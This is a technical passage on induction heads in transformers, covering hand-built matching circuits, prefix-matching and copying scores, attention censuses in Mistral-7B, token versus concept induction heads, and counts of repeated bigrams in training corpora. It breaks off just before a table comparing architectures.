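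*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proved that two heads in a transformer's first layer are enough to record the last k tokens, for any k, and that one is enough if the network between the layers helps. A head can pack the last k tokens into one vector by giving them weights in the proportions 1, 3, 9 and so on, so that different contexts never add up to the same vector. The second layer measures the angle between two such vectors, which is zero only when the contexts match exactly. This construction shows that a two-layer transformer can represent the matching, but the paper's proof about learning covers only a simplified model that matches a single token.

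### The running example with three-token contexts

In this example, k = 3, β is the same at every place, and there is no beginning-of-sequence token. The text has 13 tokens, and the first three don't have three tokens before them, which leaves ten candidates. The current context is "the red cat". "Sat" came after the same three tokens. "Ran" came after "the old cat", which agrees only at the first and third tokens. The contexts of the other eight candidates don't agree at any place.

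| Candidate | Places that agree | Weight | Share for β = 1 | Share for β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sat | 3 | e<sup>3β</sup> | 0.566 | 0.866 |
| ran | 2 | e<sup>2β</sup> | 0.208 | 0.117 |
| the other eight together | 0 | 8 | 0.226 | 0.017 |

For β = 1, the weights are 20.1, 7.4 and 8, so "sat" has a probability of 20.1/35.5, or about 0.57. For β = 2, the weights are 403.4, 54.6 and 8, and the probability rises to about 0.87. If the next token is "sat", raising β from 1 to 2 reduces the loss from 0.57 to 0.14 nats but doesn't change the accuracy, because "sat" is the top prediction either way. At β = 0, the context has no effect, and each of the ten candidates has a probability of 0.1.

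The same estimate can be read as a mixture of n-gram counts of every order, which is how D'Angelo and colleagues connect the circuit to older language models. Write γ for e<sup>β</sup> − 1. The weight of "sat" is then

e<sup>3β</sup> = (1 + γ)<sup>3</sup> = 1 + 3γ + 3γ<sup>2</sup> + γ<sup>3</sup>

The four terms count the ways of choosing none, one, two or all three of the agreeing places. Each candidate therefore contributes to the counts for every shorter context that it also matches. In the example, the mixture is:

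| Tokens that must agree | Probability of "sat" | Share of the mixture, β = 1 | Share of the mixture, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | 28% | 2% |
| one | 0.60 | 24% | 7% |
| two | 0.75 | 33% | 35% |
| all three | 1.00 | 14% | 56% |

Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, a standard method for n-gram models, also mixes predictions from contexts of different lengths, but its shares are usually the same for every text. In the circuit, the shares depend on the counts. If the full context has never occurred before, its share is zero and the prediction comes from the shorter contexts. The circuit also counts matches with gaps, such as "the … cat", which Jelinek–Mercer smoothing does not.

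### How shorter matches can outvote the longest one

The circuit adds up the weights of all candidates, so it only approximates the longest-match rule. If β is the same for every place, a candidate that agrees at j places has a weight of e<sup>jβ</sup>. If n candidates share a different successor and each agree at one place fewer, their total weight is n·e<sup>(j−1)β</sup>. They outweigh the longer match when n > e<sup>β</sup>, which takes at least three candidates for β = 1 and eight for β = 2.

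For example, if "the old cat ran ." is inserted twice more before the final "the red cat", there are three candidates for "ran". With β = 1, their total weight is 22.2, against 20.1 for "sat", so the circuit's top prediction changes to "ran", while longest-match copying still predicts "sat". With β = 2, "sat" has the larger weight, 403 against 164.

A single best match is guaranteed to outweigh the other candidates combined only if e<sup>β</sup> is larger than the number of those candidates. In a context of 1,000 tokens, this requires a β of about 6.9. But the guarantee isn't always desirable, because the longest match can be a worse guide than several shorter ones if it has occurred only once.

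The circuit also differs from the longest-match rule when matches have gaps. Suppose a text contains "the red dog barked" and "an old cat slept", and ends in "the red cat". The longest-match rule copies "slept", because it compares the last tokens first, and "cat" doesn't match the "dog" before "barked". With equal β, the circuit ranks "barked" higher, because its context matches in two places. Raising β increases the difference. The circuit can avoid this by giving recent tokens more weight. If β<sub>1</sub> is larger than β<sub>2</sub> and β<sub>3</sub> together, a context whose last token matches always outranks one whose last token doesn't.

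The number of recorded tokens also limits which match lengths the circuit can distinguish. With k = 3, the circuit gives a match of ten tokens the same weight as a match of three. A program that scores longest-match copying on a text therefore doesn't reproduce this circuit's predictions, even if the circuit only copies.

### The beginning-of-sequence token as a fallback

Many models put a special token at the start of every text. Elhage and colleagues observed that an induction head attends to this token when it finds no match. The values at such positions are small, so the head adds little to the logits. Attention weights must add up to one, so without such a token, softmax would have to distribute all of the attention among irrelevant tokens.

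In the construction of D'Angelo and colleagues, the special token has a score of κ in every context, and its value is spread evenly over the vocabulary. It therefore adds e<sup>κ</sup>/D to the weight of every token, including those that have not occurred yet. Statisticians call this a pseudo-count because it has the same effect as a few invented observations.

Suppose that β is so large that only exact matches count, and that κ = kβ + ln(αD), where α is the pseudo-count for each token. The special token then has the same weight as αD exact matches, which gives

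P(m) = (N(m) + α) / (N + αD)

Here N is the number of times the full context occurred earlier, and N(m) is the number of those times that m came next. The running example has seven different tokens and one exact match, so with α = 1 (Laplace smoothing), the probability of "sat" is 2/8 and that of each other token is 1/8. With α = 0.1, the probability of "sat" rises to 1.1/1.7, or about 0.65.

With a real vocabulary, α would have to be far smaller. If there are 50,000 tokens, a single match would give its successor a probability of 0.004% with α = 1 and about 50% with α = 1/50,000.

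### What trained models learned

To find out whether training leads to the same circuit, D'Angelo and colleagues used sequences from a vocabulary of five tokens, in which the probabilities of the next token depend only on the last two. They drew new probabilities for each sequence, so a model could learn them only from the sequence itself. Counting which tokens follow each pair is unreliable, because each of the 25 possible pairs occurs only about once on average in a sequence of 32 tokens.

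The researchers compared three models: the circuit with weights set by hand, a simplified transformer of the same form with trained weights, and a standard two-layer transformer with feed-forward layers. They trained each of the last two on a million batches of 32 sequences, computing the loss only on the final token. They scored all three by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and true probabilities, which is zero when the two are identical.

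In the first task, the probabilities for each of the 25 contexts were independent of those for the others. The best predictor then adds a pseudo-count of 1 to each exact count. With no beginning-of-sequence token and β = 100, the hand-set circuit counted only exact matches and did badly on short sequences. It came close to the best predictor when β increased with sequence length, following an approximate formula that gives about 2.0 for 64 tokens and 4.4 for 1,024. It therefore takes eight matches that are one token shorter to outweigh an exact match at 64 tokens, and 86 at 1,024. With a beginning-of-sequence token, even a very large β gave nearly optimal predictions. The trained models did about as well as the best hand-set version in both cases. They spread attention over partial matches when they had no beginning-of-sequence token, and divided it between exact matches and that token when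 they had one.

In the second task, contexts with the same latest token had similar probabilities, so a partial match was informative. All three kinds of model did about equally well, and better than any fixed pseudo-count. The hand-set circuit did so with only two trainable numbers, β<sub>1</sub> and β<sub>2</sub>. In the standard transformer, the two first-layer heads attended one and two positions back, and the second-layer head divided its attention between full and partial matches, even though a special token was available.

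The agreement is good evidence that a standard transformer can learn this circuit, but it comes from a vocabulary of five tokens and a task with little else to learn. One of the comparisons is also weaker evidence. D'Angelo and colleagues display the weights of a trained model without a special token, but its first layer was already a set of copying heads when training began. The comparison shows that training kept those heads and learned the second layer to go with them, but not that training would have found the first layer by itself.

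On the second task, the simplified transformer and the hand-set circuit both learned a larger β<sub>1</sub> than β<sub>2</sub>, so a match on the latest token counted for more than a match on the one before. With k = 2, a full match ranks first, a match on the latest token alone second, and a match on the older token alone third. Longest-match copying ranks single candidates the same way, except that it ignores the third kind. The main remaining difference in these models is that several weaker matches can together outweigh a stronger one. D'Angelo and colleagues note that the ranking suits their generated data, in which the latest token was more informative, but they have no proof that it is optimal. Oskin found that attention in Mistral-7B also increases with match length in ordinary prose.

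## Finding the copying heads and checking what they match

The copying head is easy to find in a two-layer model trained on five symbols. But Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads, and nothing in its architecture marks the ones that copy. Researchers therefore test every head on text whose next token can only be predicted by copying.

### The repeated-random-token test

The test has four steps:

1. Draw N random tokens from the vocabulary and write the sequence twice, after a beginning-of-sequence token.
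2. Run the model and record the attention weights of every head.
3. For each token in the second copy, find the token that followed it in the first copy. This is the token that induction would predict.
4. Average the head's attention to these tokens.

The result is the head's prefix-matching score. Write a(t, j) for the attention from position t to position j, and number the beginning-of-sequence token 0. The token at position t in the second copy first occurred at t − N, so its successor is at t − N + 1. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) gives the formula as

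PM = (1 / (N − 1)) Σ<sub>t</sub> a(t, t − N + 1), for t from N + 1 to 2N − 1

and averages it over 40 random sequences. Here is an invented example for the text "lamp seven blue often lamp seven blue often", where N = 4:

| Position t | Token | Token to copy | Its position, t − N + 1 | Attention to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | lamp | seven | 2 | 0.30 |
| 6 | seven | blue | 3 | 0.80 |
| 7 | blue | often | 4 | 0.70 |

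The head's score is the average of the last column, 0.60.

The sequence length, N, affects the score. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) uses 50 tokens, *What Survives the Reset* uses 128, and *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses 1,000 common ones. A head that spread its attention evenly over the text so far would score about 0.014, 0.005 and 0.0007 at these lengths. An untrained model scored about 0.006 with 128 tokens. The token to copy is always N − 1 positions back, so a head that only copies from nearby can pass the test with 50 tokens and fail it with 1,000. A head that always attended 49 positions back would get a perfect score for N = 50 without matching anything, but running the test at two lengths would reveal this.

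Olsson and colleagues chose random tokens to exclude heads that find the right token through corpus statistics, as the copying heads of one-layer models do. When a random sequence repeats, a head can find that token only through the repetition. They also left out the most and least common tokens. They added the beginning-of-sequence token because some heads that match prefixes on real text get unusually low scores without it.

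### Checking that the head copies

An induction head must also raise the attended token's logit. To check this, researchers multiply the vector the head adds by the model's output matrix to get the head's direct contribution to every logit. Olsson and colleagues subtract the mean contribution, set negative values to zero, and compare the attended token with the others in the sequence. On their scale, a head scores 1 if it raises only the attended token and −1 if it raises only other tokens.

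This check covers only the direct path from the head to the output. Aoyama and colleagues point out that it misses any effect through later layers, so a head can fail the check and still help the model copy. The two scores were highly correlated in the models they trained, so they mainly report the prefix-matching score.

The two scores agree less well in a larger model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and counted a head as an induction head only if it was in the top 5% on both prefix matching and copying. The top 5% is about 51 heads, but only seven were in both groups. If the scores were unrelated, we would expect two or three, so the scores are associated. Still, most of the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores were not among the strongest direct copiers.

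*What Survives the Reset* describes a case in which better prefix matching came with worse copying. One induction head in its 12-layer model had a prefix-matching score of 0.70. Replacing the output of the first feed-forward layer with its average raised the head's score to 0.80, but it also raised the model's loss on copying from 6.2 to 7.8. The head still attended to the right positions, but the vectors there probably contained less information about which token to copy.

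### Choosing a threshold

Researchers set the cut-off for an induction head in different ways. The choice matters more in large models, where Olsson and colleagues found that high and low scores were less sharply divided. *What Survives the Reset* requires a prefix-matching score above 0.3 for an induction head and an average attention above 0.5 to the preceding token for a previous-token head. A percentile cut-off, like the one in the Llama study, selects the same number of heads on each test from any model, even one that can't copy. The speech-recognition study takes the k highest-scoring heads and compares the effect of blocking them with the effect of blocking k random heads from the same layers.

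Different methods can give quite different lists of induction heads. In GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues labelled heads 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9 as induction heads, where the first number is the layer and the second the head. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) used its own scores and kept the label for only two of the four, 5.5 and 6.9.

A list of copying heads from one model is also little help in finding them in another, even if the architecture is the same. *What Survives the Reset* trained a network three times from the same initial weights, except for new embeddings, and varied the tokenizer and the order of the data. Induction heads formed in 12 places in total, none of them shared between runs.

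### What random tokens leave out

The standard test provides almost no information about how long a match a head needs. At the second token of the second copy, the match is two tokens long, and it grows by one token at every step. With N = 50, 48 of the 49 positions averaged have a match of at least two tokens. A head that ignores one-token matches can therefore score nearly as high as one that needs only a single matching token.

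*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found such a difference between heads 5.1 and 5.5 of GPT-2 Small by varying the length of the repeated passage. Head 5.1 scored below 0.3 on one-token matches and above 0.7 on longer ones, while head 5.5 already scored about 0.7 on one-token matches. The researchers then took real text containing matches of at least two tokens and replaced one of the matching tokens, leaving a one-token match. Head 5.1's average attention to the token that induction would copy fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's stayed at 0.43. In the running example, we would expect head 5.1 to strongly favour "sat", which follows the longer match, over "ran".

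Random text also can't show how a head uses grammar, near-matches in meaning or multiple earlier occurrences of a token, because these are absent or rare in it. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, measured how much exact matching explains in two-layer attention-only models. Scherlis replaced a head's attention with an idealized pattern and calculated how much of the increase in loss from removing the head this recovered. For a previous-token head, attending exactly one position back recovered 99%. For an induction head, attending only to the first token and to exact one-token matches recovered about 65%, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10%. About a quarter of the induction head's effect on the loss therefore came from something else, such as longer or approximate matches.

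### A census of attention in four novels

Oskin measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend in ordinary prose. The measurements cover attention from 102,400 positions in 100 windows of 2,048 tokens, taken from four Project Gutenberg novels.

Sixty percent of all attention went to sinks, the tokens where heads park attention they have no use for. Oskin counts as sinks the beginning-of-sequence token, the first 64 positions of each window, newlines, and any token that takes more than 5% of a window's attention. The remaining attention divides as follows:

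| Where the attention goes | Share outside the sinks |
|---|---|
| The current token and the 64 before it, unless listed below | 52.5% |
| Content tokens 65 or more positions back | 18.4% |
| Function tokens, such as articles and commas, 65 or more positions back | 17.3% |
| Sentence and paragraph starts, numbers, formatting, matching quotes and brackets | 5.8% |
| An earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token before it | 2.5% |
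| The token after the last occurrence of the current token | 1.7% |
| The same, but matching the model's internal vectors instead of tokens | 1.7% |

One-token induction thus receives 1.7% of the attention outside the sinks, or about 0.7% of all attention. This is an average over heads, and a few heads give it far more. Head 18.0 gave about half of its attention outside the sinks to tokens that followed a match. The 1.7% also counts only the token after the most recent occurrence, though an induction head may copy tokens that followed earlier occurrences too. Nor does the share of attention measure induction's share of accuracy, because a head that matters at only a few positions may determine the prediction there.

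To find out whether longer matches attract more attention, Oskin had to separate the effect of matching from that of distance, since heads generally attend more to nearby tokens. The measure is called lift:

lift = attention to tokens after a match of length m / the head's average attention at the same distance

A lift of 1 means that the match makes no difference. Over all heads, weighted by how much attention each gives outside the sinks, the results were:

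| Match length | Lift, all heads | Lift, head 18.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 1.71 | 20.7 |
| 2 tokens | 3.80 | 176.3 |
| 3 or more tokens | 4.6 | 147.0 |

Many heads show this pattern. Of the 107 heads Oskin found with a lift of at least 3 for one-token matches, 101 had a lift at least 1.5 times higher for longer matches.

Oskin considers this the same exponential weighting by overlap that D'Angelo and colleagues found in their small models. The lift does rise with overlap, but the evidence that it rises exponentially is weak. An exponential with equal weights would multiply the lift by the same factor for each additional token, but the pooled lift rises by a factor of 2.2 from one token to two and only 1.2 from two tokens to three or more. We would expect this levelling-off if many heads had access to only about two earlier tokens.

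### Comparing the heads with a longest-match rule

Heads that prefer longer matches may still copy from a different place than the longest-match rule does. Oskin tested this with the sixteen heads behind the copy rule for novels. These heads are in layers 12 to 22 and attend to distant earlier occurrences of the current token. Oskin selected the heads on one half of the novels and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves. Thirteen heads were selected both times.

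The rule copies the token that followed the current token at the occurrence the heads attend to. Its gain is the rise in the word-based predictor's agreement with Mistral-7B's first choice. The same procedure with other ways of choosing the occurrence gives a comparison:

| Occurrence to copy from | Gain in agreement, two test halves (points) |
|---|---|
| The one the sixteen heads attend to | 1.56 and 1.60 |
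| Four text-only rules, including the longest match | 0.83 to 0.96 |
| The one that all 1,024 heads together attend to | 0.77 and 0.38 |
| The latest | 0.59 and 0.74 |
| A random one | 0.30 and 0.49 |
| One with the most frequent successor | 0.16 and 0.62 |

Each half had more than 230,000 positions, so a gain of 1.6 points is about 3,700 more agreements. Adding the heads' predictions to the best text-only rule still gave gains of 0.90 and 0.94 points. The heads therefore supply information that the text-only rules lack.

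The longest-match rule and the heads pointed to the same earlier occurrence in 44% of cases on one half and 51% on the other. In about 10% of cases, the heads led to the model's choice and the longest match didn't. In those cases, the heads usually attended to an occurrence that wasn't the most recent, and about four times out of five its match length was only one.

For example, the heads completed "to pay the" with "coach" from an earlier "to tell the coach" in the same scene. They completed "said the" from "said my convict to the sergeant", hundreds of tokens earlier. In both examples, the word before "the" is different in the earlier text, so the heads must be using something else, probably the scene or the person being talked about. A program that only compares tokens would miss these connections.

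However, Oskin picked these cases because the longest-match rule failed in them, so low overlap is expected. Oskin did not measure how common low-overlap occurrences are among all candidates. The examples show that the heads use more than the matching tokens, but not that they ignore those tokens, and the lift figures suggest that the heads do use them.

The sixteen heads are part of Mistral-7B, so a rule that follows their attention has an advantage at imitating the model's predictions. If the model wrongly copies a name, a copy rule that makes the same mistake counts as agreeing. A gain of 1.6 points in agreement could therefore correspond to a larger or smaller gain in next-token accuracy.

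Oskin did not ablate any heads. The model might have made the same predictions without these sixteen, using other heads or its knowledge of the language. The census is also limited to novels and to windows of 2,048 tokens. Oskin notes that the shares of attention to sinks and to distant content depend on the window length.

### Heads that copy tokens and heads that copy meanings

A model can repeat a word without copying its tokens one by one. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy the next token, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. Suppose the model is about to copy "windowpane", which its tokenizer splits into "window", "p" and "ane". A token induction head attends to "window", the next token to copy. A concept induction head attends to "ane", because the vector at a word's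 last token usually holds the most information about the word's meaning.

Feucht and colleagues find both kinds by moving a head's output from one run of the model to another. For concept heads, the procedure with the word "waxwing", split into "w", "ax" and "wing", is:

1. Write some random tokens followed by "waxwing", then repeat the random tokens and add "w". The model can predict "ax" by copying.
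2. Make a second text in which different random tokens replace the entire first half, including "waxwing". There is now nothing to copy.
3. Run the model on the second text, but at the last random token before "w", replace one head's output with its output from the first text.
4. Measure how much this raises the probability of "ax" after "w".

The head's output enters the model one token before "w", but the test measures a token that comes after "w". A head that raises the probability of "ax" is therefore likely to carry information about the whole word. The concept copying score is the average increase over 1,024 names and other multi-token phrases. For the token copying score, random tokens take the place of "waxwing", and the measure is the increase in the probability of the very next token. (To avoid tokens that the model rarely saw in training, Feucht and colleagues take their random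 tokens from shuffled documents.)

Across four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the two scores were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated. Some heads also raised the probability of the second of two random tokens, but the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for real phrases. Concept heads are therefore unlikely to simply copy several tokens at once.

The strongest evidence for two separate routes comes from ablation. Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words and then the first nine entries of a second list, which could be translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. They replaced the output of the highest-scoring heads with its average over 1,024 documents and tested whether the model could still supply the tenth entry. In Llama-2-7b, the results were:

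| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Still works |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Still works | Gets much worse |
| Copying English words | Still works | Still works |

Each ablation damages a task that the other leaves intact, so the difference can't simply be that one set of heads matters more in general. Either set can copy English words, so the model can still copy them after either ablation alone.

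With 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2-7b paraphrased, instead of repeating, a sentence that had already appeared twice. It changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and dropped "not without pleasure". Llama-3-8b turned a Python loop into a shorter expression with the same effect.

The separation is less clean in some cases. In Pythia-6.9b, ablating token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation, but suggest that the two kinds of induction may be partly fused because the model trained on much less text than the others. In OLMo-2-7b, ablating concept heads also reduced the copying of random tokens. Even in Llama-2-7b, the contrast was weaker for single-token words, where the next token is also the end of the word.

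Two further experiments support the idea that concept heads carry meaning. In the first, Feucht and colleagues recorded the output of 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7b was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and inserted it while the model was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child", so the inserted output changed the word's meaning without changing the output language.

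In the other experiment, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, summed the OV weight matrices of 80 concept heads and used the result to transform the model's vectors for single words. They tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China, where the nearest word should be Beijing. The transformation raised accuracy from 47% to 80%. The matrices of token heads worked better for spelling changes, such as turning "dance" into "dancing".

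A head that scores low on the random-token test may still copy. Random tokens have no shared meaning for a concept head to copy, and the test measures attention to the next token, not to the end of a word. Some of the strongest concept heads in Llama-2-7b reached only about 0.20 on a version of the prefix-matching score, so a threshold of 0.3 would probably exclude them. If we ablate only the heads above that threshold, the model may still copy familiar words using the remaining heads.

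### What a high score supports

A head that has a high prefix-matching score and also raises the attended token's logit can copy arbitrary tokens after a match, which makes it a good candidate for ablation. But we can't tell from the score how often the head copies in ordinary text, or whether copying is its main function. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small and found only 14 that seemed to have a single function. Head 10.2, by contrast, both copies digits from earlier in a text and helps to complete web addresses.

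The score also doesn't measure how much accuracy depends on the head. A high-scoring head may copy tokens that n-gram statistics already predict, or other heads may copy the same tokens when it is removed. Estimating its contribution requires ablating it and measuring the loss on ordinary text, preferably with ablations of random heads from the same layers as a control.

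## Counting the tokens that copying could predict

The number of repeated-bigram positions shows how often exact copying could be right. One pass through the text is enough to count them:

1. Divide the text into contexts of a fixed length, and start each one with an empty list of pairs.
2. At each position, look up the pair formed by the previous token and the current one.
3. If the pair is already on the list, count the position. Otherwise, add the pair to the list.
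4. Divide the count by the number of tokens. The result is the coverage of copying.

Suppose the running example continues with "sat", which makes 14 tokens:

> the red cat sat . the old cat ran . the red cat sat

The last four tokens all complete a pair that has occurred before: ". the", "the red", "red cat" and "cat sat". Coverage is therefore 4 out of 14, or 29%. A copy rule makes a prediction wherever the previous token has occurred before, which happens six times:

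| Position | Previous token | Its earlier successors | Actual token | Repeated pair? | Copy after latest one-token match | Copy after longest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | the | red | old | no | red | red |
| 9 | cat | sat | ran | no | sat | sat |
| 11 | . | the | the | yes | the | the |
| 12 | the | red, old | red | yes | old | old |
| 13 | red | cat | cat | yes | cat | cat |
| 14 | cat | sat, ran | sat | yes | ran | sat |

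Copying after the latest one-token match gets two of the six right, and longest-match copying gets three. Over the whole text, their accuracies are 14% and 21%. Neither reaches the upper limit of 29%, which includes every position where any earlier successor is correct, even if the rule chooses a different one. At position 12, for example, "the" has been followed once by "red" and once by "old". The correct token is "red", but both rules choose "old".

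### Frequency and reliability

Coverage combines how often there is something to copy with how often the text then repeats itself. Aoyama and colleagues separate the two. Call a token repeated if it has already occurred in the context, and a pair repeated if the same two tokens have already occurred side by side. Then

frequency = repeated tokens / all tokens

reliability = repeated pairs / repeated tokens

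and coverage is frequency times reliability. The running example has seven repeated tokens ("the" and "cat" twice each, and "red", "sat" and the full stop once each) and four repeated pairs. Its frequency is 7/14, or 0.50, and its reliability is 4/7, or 0.57. The seventh repeated token is the final "sat", which has no successor, so the copy rule makes only six predictions. In a context of several hundred tokens, this difference hardly matters.

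Copying can be much more useful in one text than in another with the same coverage. If the frequency is 0.5 and the reliability is 0.2, coverage is 10%, and a rule that always copies is wrong at least four times out of five. Coverage is also 10% if the frequency is 0.1 and the reliability is 1, but then some earlier successor is always correct.

The difference also matters for whether a model learns to copy. Aoyama and colleagues generated training text from the token-pair statistics of web pages, setting frequency and reliability in the second half of each 64-token context. They trained 60 small two-layer models, one for each combination of settings. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed. With the numbers swapped, they didn't, even though the number of repeated pairs was the same. The researchers fitted an approximate boundary, above which induction heads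 form:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency<sup>−0.378</sup>

In the fit, the strength of the best induction head was more than twice as sensitive to reliability as to frequency. Coverage alone is therefore a poor guide to how strongly training on a corpus encourages copying.

### Matching on one token or two

Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, report the figures needed to calculate both measures for natural text. They used 100,000 sequences of 512 tokens from Dolma, the corpus on which the OLMo-2 models were trained. Their main subject was how well the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model reproduces the predictions of the 13-billion-parameter one. The small model usually did worse in rare contexts, but in one band of rare contexts the two models agreed closely. To find out why, the researchers counted how often the preceding one or two tokens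 had occurred earlier in the sequence, and how often the actual next token had followed them there:

| | Outside the band | In the band |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token occurred earlier | 47% | 74% |
| It was followed by the same next token | 11.2% | 61% |
| Reliability of one-token matches | 24% | 82% |
| Previous two tokens occurred earlier | 11% | 36% |
| They were followed by the same next token | 3.4% | 33% |
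| Reliability of two-token matches | 31% | 92% |

(Each reliability is the second figure in its group divided by the first.) Outside the band, requiring a second matching token raises reliability from 24% to 31% but reduces coverage by more than two thirds. Counting only two-token matches therefore leaves out many tokens that a one-token induction head could copy. In the running example, two-token matches occur at three positions and include the right successor at two of them.

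Ordinary Dolma text has a frequency of 0.47 and a reliability of 0.24. This is just above the boundary that Aoyama and colleagues fitted, which is a reliability of about 0.21 at that frequency. The comparison is rough because the boundary comes from generated text and much shorter contexts.

The high counts in the band suggest that both models copy there, but they don't show that the models used an induction head to do it. Zucchet and colleagues point out that an induction head would be enough to make the predictions in the examples they inspected. However, those examples include several Bible verses and entries from a reference work on countries, and both models had trained on this corpus, so they may have memorised such passages. The researchers also had to estimate how rare each context was from the number of contexts with similar internal vectors. This estimate was unreliable for rare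 contexts in a test on artificial text, where they knew the true frequencies.

### Why published counts differ

Counts of repeated pairs range from about a tenth of tokens to more than two fifths. The next table adds associative-recall hits, the repeated pairs that are also rare in the training corpus:

| Source | Text | Tokenizer | Repeated pairs | Associative-recall hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
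| Zucchet and colleagues | Dolma, outside the band | OLMo-2 | 11.2% | – |
| Lindqvist and Orvieto | FineWeb-Edu | GPT-2 | 19.9% | 2.4% |
| Lindqvist and Orvieto | FineWeb-Edu | Llama-2 | 22.7% | 1.7% |
| Lindqvist and Orvieto | Pile, part | Llama-2 | 40.8% | 3.8% |
| Lindqvist and Orvieto | Pile, part | GPT-2 | 43.7% | 4.3% |
| Arora and colleagues | Pile | GPT-2 | – | 6.4% |

The 31.7% of training tokens that Şahin and colleagues excluded from the loss falls within this range.

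The number of repeated pairs depends most on the type of text. With the same tokenizer, the Pile has about twice as many as FineWeb-Edu. In another corpus, RedPajama, Arora and colleagues found the most repetition in scientific papers, GitHub code and programming questions. They left out pairs containing punctuation or very common words, so pairs like "of the" don't affect the result. Papers repeat technical terms, citations and formatting commands, and code repeats the names of functions and variables.

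Copying could predict a larger share of tokens in a longer context, which contains more earlier pairs. Aoyama and colleagues found that more than 95% of passages of 16 tokens or fewer had no repeated pair, while passages of 1,024 tokens almost always had one. The Dolma sequences were 512 tokens long, while Lindqvist and Orvieto used 2,048 tokens for the counts in the table. This difference probably explains part of the gap between 11.2% and about 20%. The effect should weaken beyond a certain length, because Arora and colleagues found that most associative-recall hits on the Pile were within 100 tokens of the earlier pair, with a long tail of more distant ones.

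The tokenizer has a less predictable effect. Changing from Llama-2's tokenizer to GPT-2's lowered the number of repeated pairs in FineWeb-Edu but raised it in the Pile. Aoyama and colleagues note that splitting words into pieces inflates the count. If a tokenizer splits "Tobrel" into "Tob" and "rel", every later mention of the name repeats that pair, even when the words around it are new.

All these counts cover only exact matches, so coverage is not an upper limit on what a model can gain from its context. Arora and colleagues give the example of a text about someone who can't afford an iPhone and buys an Android phone instead. A model may later use that passage to predict that the Android phone was "cheaper", even though no pair of tokens repeats.

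### Excluding pairs the corpus already supplies

To leave out pairs that a model could have memorised, Arora and colleagues count a repeated pair as an associative-recall hit only if it occurs at most 1,250 times in 10 billion tokens of training text. In the running example, this limit would certainly exclude ". the" but might keep "cat sat". In Lindqvist and Orvieto's counts, it removes about nine out of ten repeated pairs.

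The threshold is on how often a pair occurs, but a rare pair can still be predictable. If a token occurs 1,000 times in the corpus and is always followed by the same second token, the pair is rare enough to count as a hit, but an n-gram table would predict the second token perfectly. This is likely to happen with the pieces of unusual words. The number of hits therefore doesn't measure exactly what copying adds to n-gram statistics.

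The count also depends on the corpus. Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated the procedure on the Pile with the same tokenizer as Arora and colleagues and found 4.3% instead of 6.4%. Their version of the Pile omits, for copyright reasons, several collections of books, subtitles and web pages that made up about a quarter of the original data. They think the different mix of text and the resulting frequency estimates may explain the remaining difference.

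### Associative recall and the gap between architectures

Arora and colleagues introduced this count to explain why some alternatives to attention predict text less well. They compared attention with gated convolutions, which combine earlier tokens using filters that stay the same for every text. Such a filter can easily give weight to the token ten places back, but it can't readily look for wherever "Tobrel" last occurred. To find out how much of the difference came from recall, they calculated

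gap share = p × (L<sub>hits</sub> − A<sub>hits</sub>) / (L<sub>all</sub> − A<sub>all</sub>)

where p is the fraction of tokens that are hits, L is the mean loss of the model under test and A is that of the attention model. The subscripts show whether the mean is over hits or all tokens. The result is the fraction of the overall gap that would close if the model matched attention on the hits and stayed the same elsewhere.

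For example, H3, a gated convolution with 357 million parameters, had a loss of 1.57 nats on hits and 2.34 overall. The attention model of similar size had losses of 0.69 and 2.25. With p = 0.064, the formula gives 0.064 × 0.88 / 0.09, or about 63%. The published figure is 65.8%, and rounding accounts for part of the difference.

Arora and colleagues' headline figure, 82%, is the average for three kinds of gated convolution, each at three sizes. The nine values range from 58% to 100%. The formula can give more than 100% when a model does better than attention on the other tokens, so they cap the result at 100%. One of the nine values, 98.2% for the Hyena model with 358 million parameters, doesn't fit the published perplexities, which give about 70%. Correcting it would lower the average to slightly below 80%.

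A larger Hyena model, with 1.4 billion parameters, was also behind on ordinary tokens, and hits accounted for a much smaller share of the gap, 40.3%. The published losses are consistent with each other only if hits made up about 11% of the tokens in this comparison. If hits made up 6.4%, their share of the gap would be about 23%. The larger Hyena was still much weaker on hits, with a loss of 1.23 nats, compared with 0.88 for an attention model with only 70 million parameters.

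A gap share only assigns a difference in loss to a group of tokens. Arora and colleagues also tested the explanation by changing the architecture. They added attention to a simple gated convolution, only at repeated-bigram positions and in fewer than 10% of its layers. This model predicted the Pile better than the full attention model, which is stronger evidence that the gated convolutions lacked the ability to look up earlier pairs.

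Newer alternatives to attention have a much smaller deficit. Lindqvist and Orvieto compared their transformer with four models of similar size that compress the whole context into a state of fixed size. All five trained on 15 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. The transformer's loss was 0.89 nats on hits and 2.39 on other tokens. Applying the gap-share formula to the rounded losses gives the last column:

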